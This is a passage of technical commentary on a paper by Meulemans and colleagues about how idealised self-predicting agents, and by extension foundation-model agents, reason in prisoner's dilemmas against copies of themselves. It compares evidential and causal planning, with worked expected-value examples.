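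An agent that links its policy to the other player's can still plan causally. Suppose it is certain that it faces a copy and has credence 0.5 that both will cooperate. When it plans causally, its credence that the copy will cooperate stays at 0.5 whichever action it considers. Cooperating then has an expected value of 1 and defecting 2, so it defects. Whether the agent follows EDT therefore depends on its planning rule, not on its self-prediction.

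Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rule. They did so because it makes cooperation possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. They also argue that interventions make sense only for an agent outside the system it is modelling, and that CDT makes an embedded agent's predictions less accurate. But the causal planner above can use every link between itself and its copy to predict what will happen, and ignore those links only when it compares its options. Once it has decided to defect, it can correctly predict that its copy will defect too. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is in valuing defection at 2 when it gets 1.

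An agent with separate hypotheses can also cooperate, for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that considers the possibility that its environment copies its moves. It comes to cooperate at the same threshold of α, because it believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, but nothing the agent observes will show that. The researchers think a large initial credence in such an environment is harder to justify than one in a universe with two copies. That is not obvious, since "repeat the agent's move" is a very short program.

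### From theorems to real systems

Foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI agents, also predict sequences of their own actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as an idealised model of such systems. They suggest that many AI agents built on the same foundation model could coordinate with little communication by reasoning that similar agents act alike.

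The theorems don't show that neural networks would choose as the ideal agents do. The ideal agents are not computable, and they update exactly on one unbroken history, whereas developers train neural networks by gradient descent on many separate episodes. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open whether performance would then decline gradually or break down.

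Whether a real system would cooperate with its copy also depends on the link it has learned between its own move and the other player's. If it learned mostly from records of people playing strangers, it might predict only a weak link. With the payoffs used here, an agent that conditioned on those predictions would defect if the difference between p and q was less than one half, even if the other player ran the same model.
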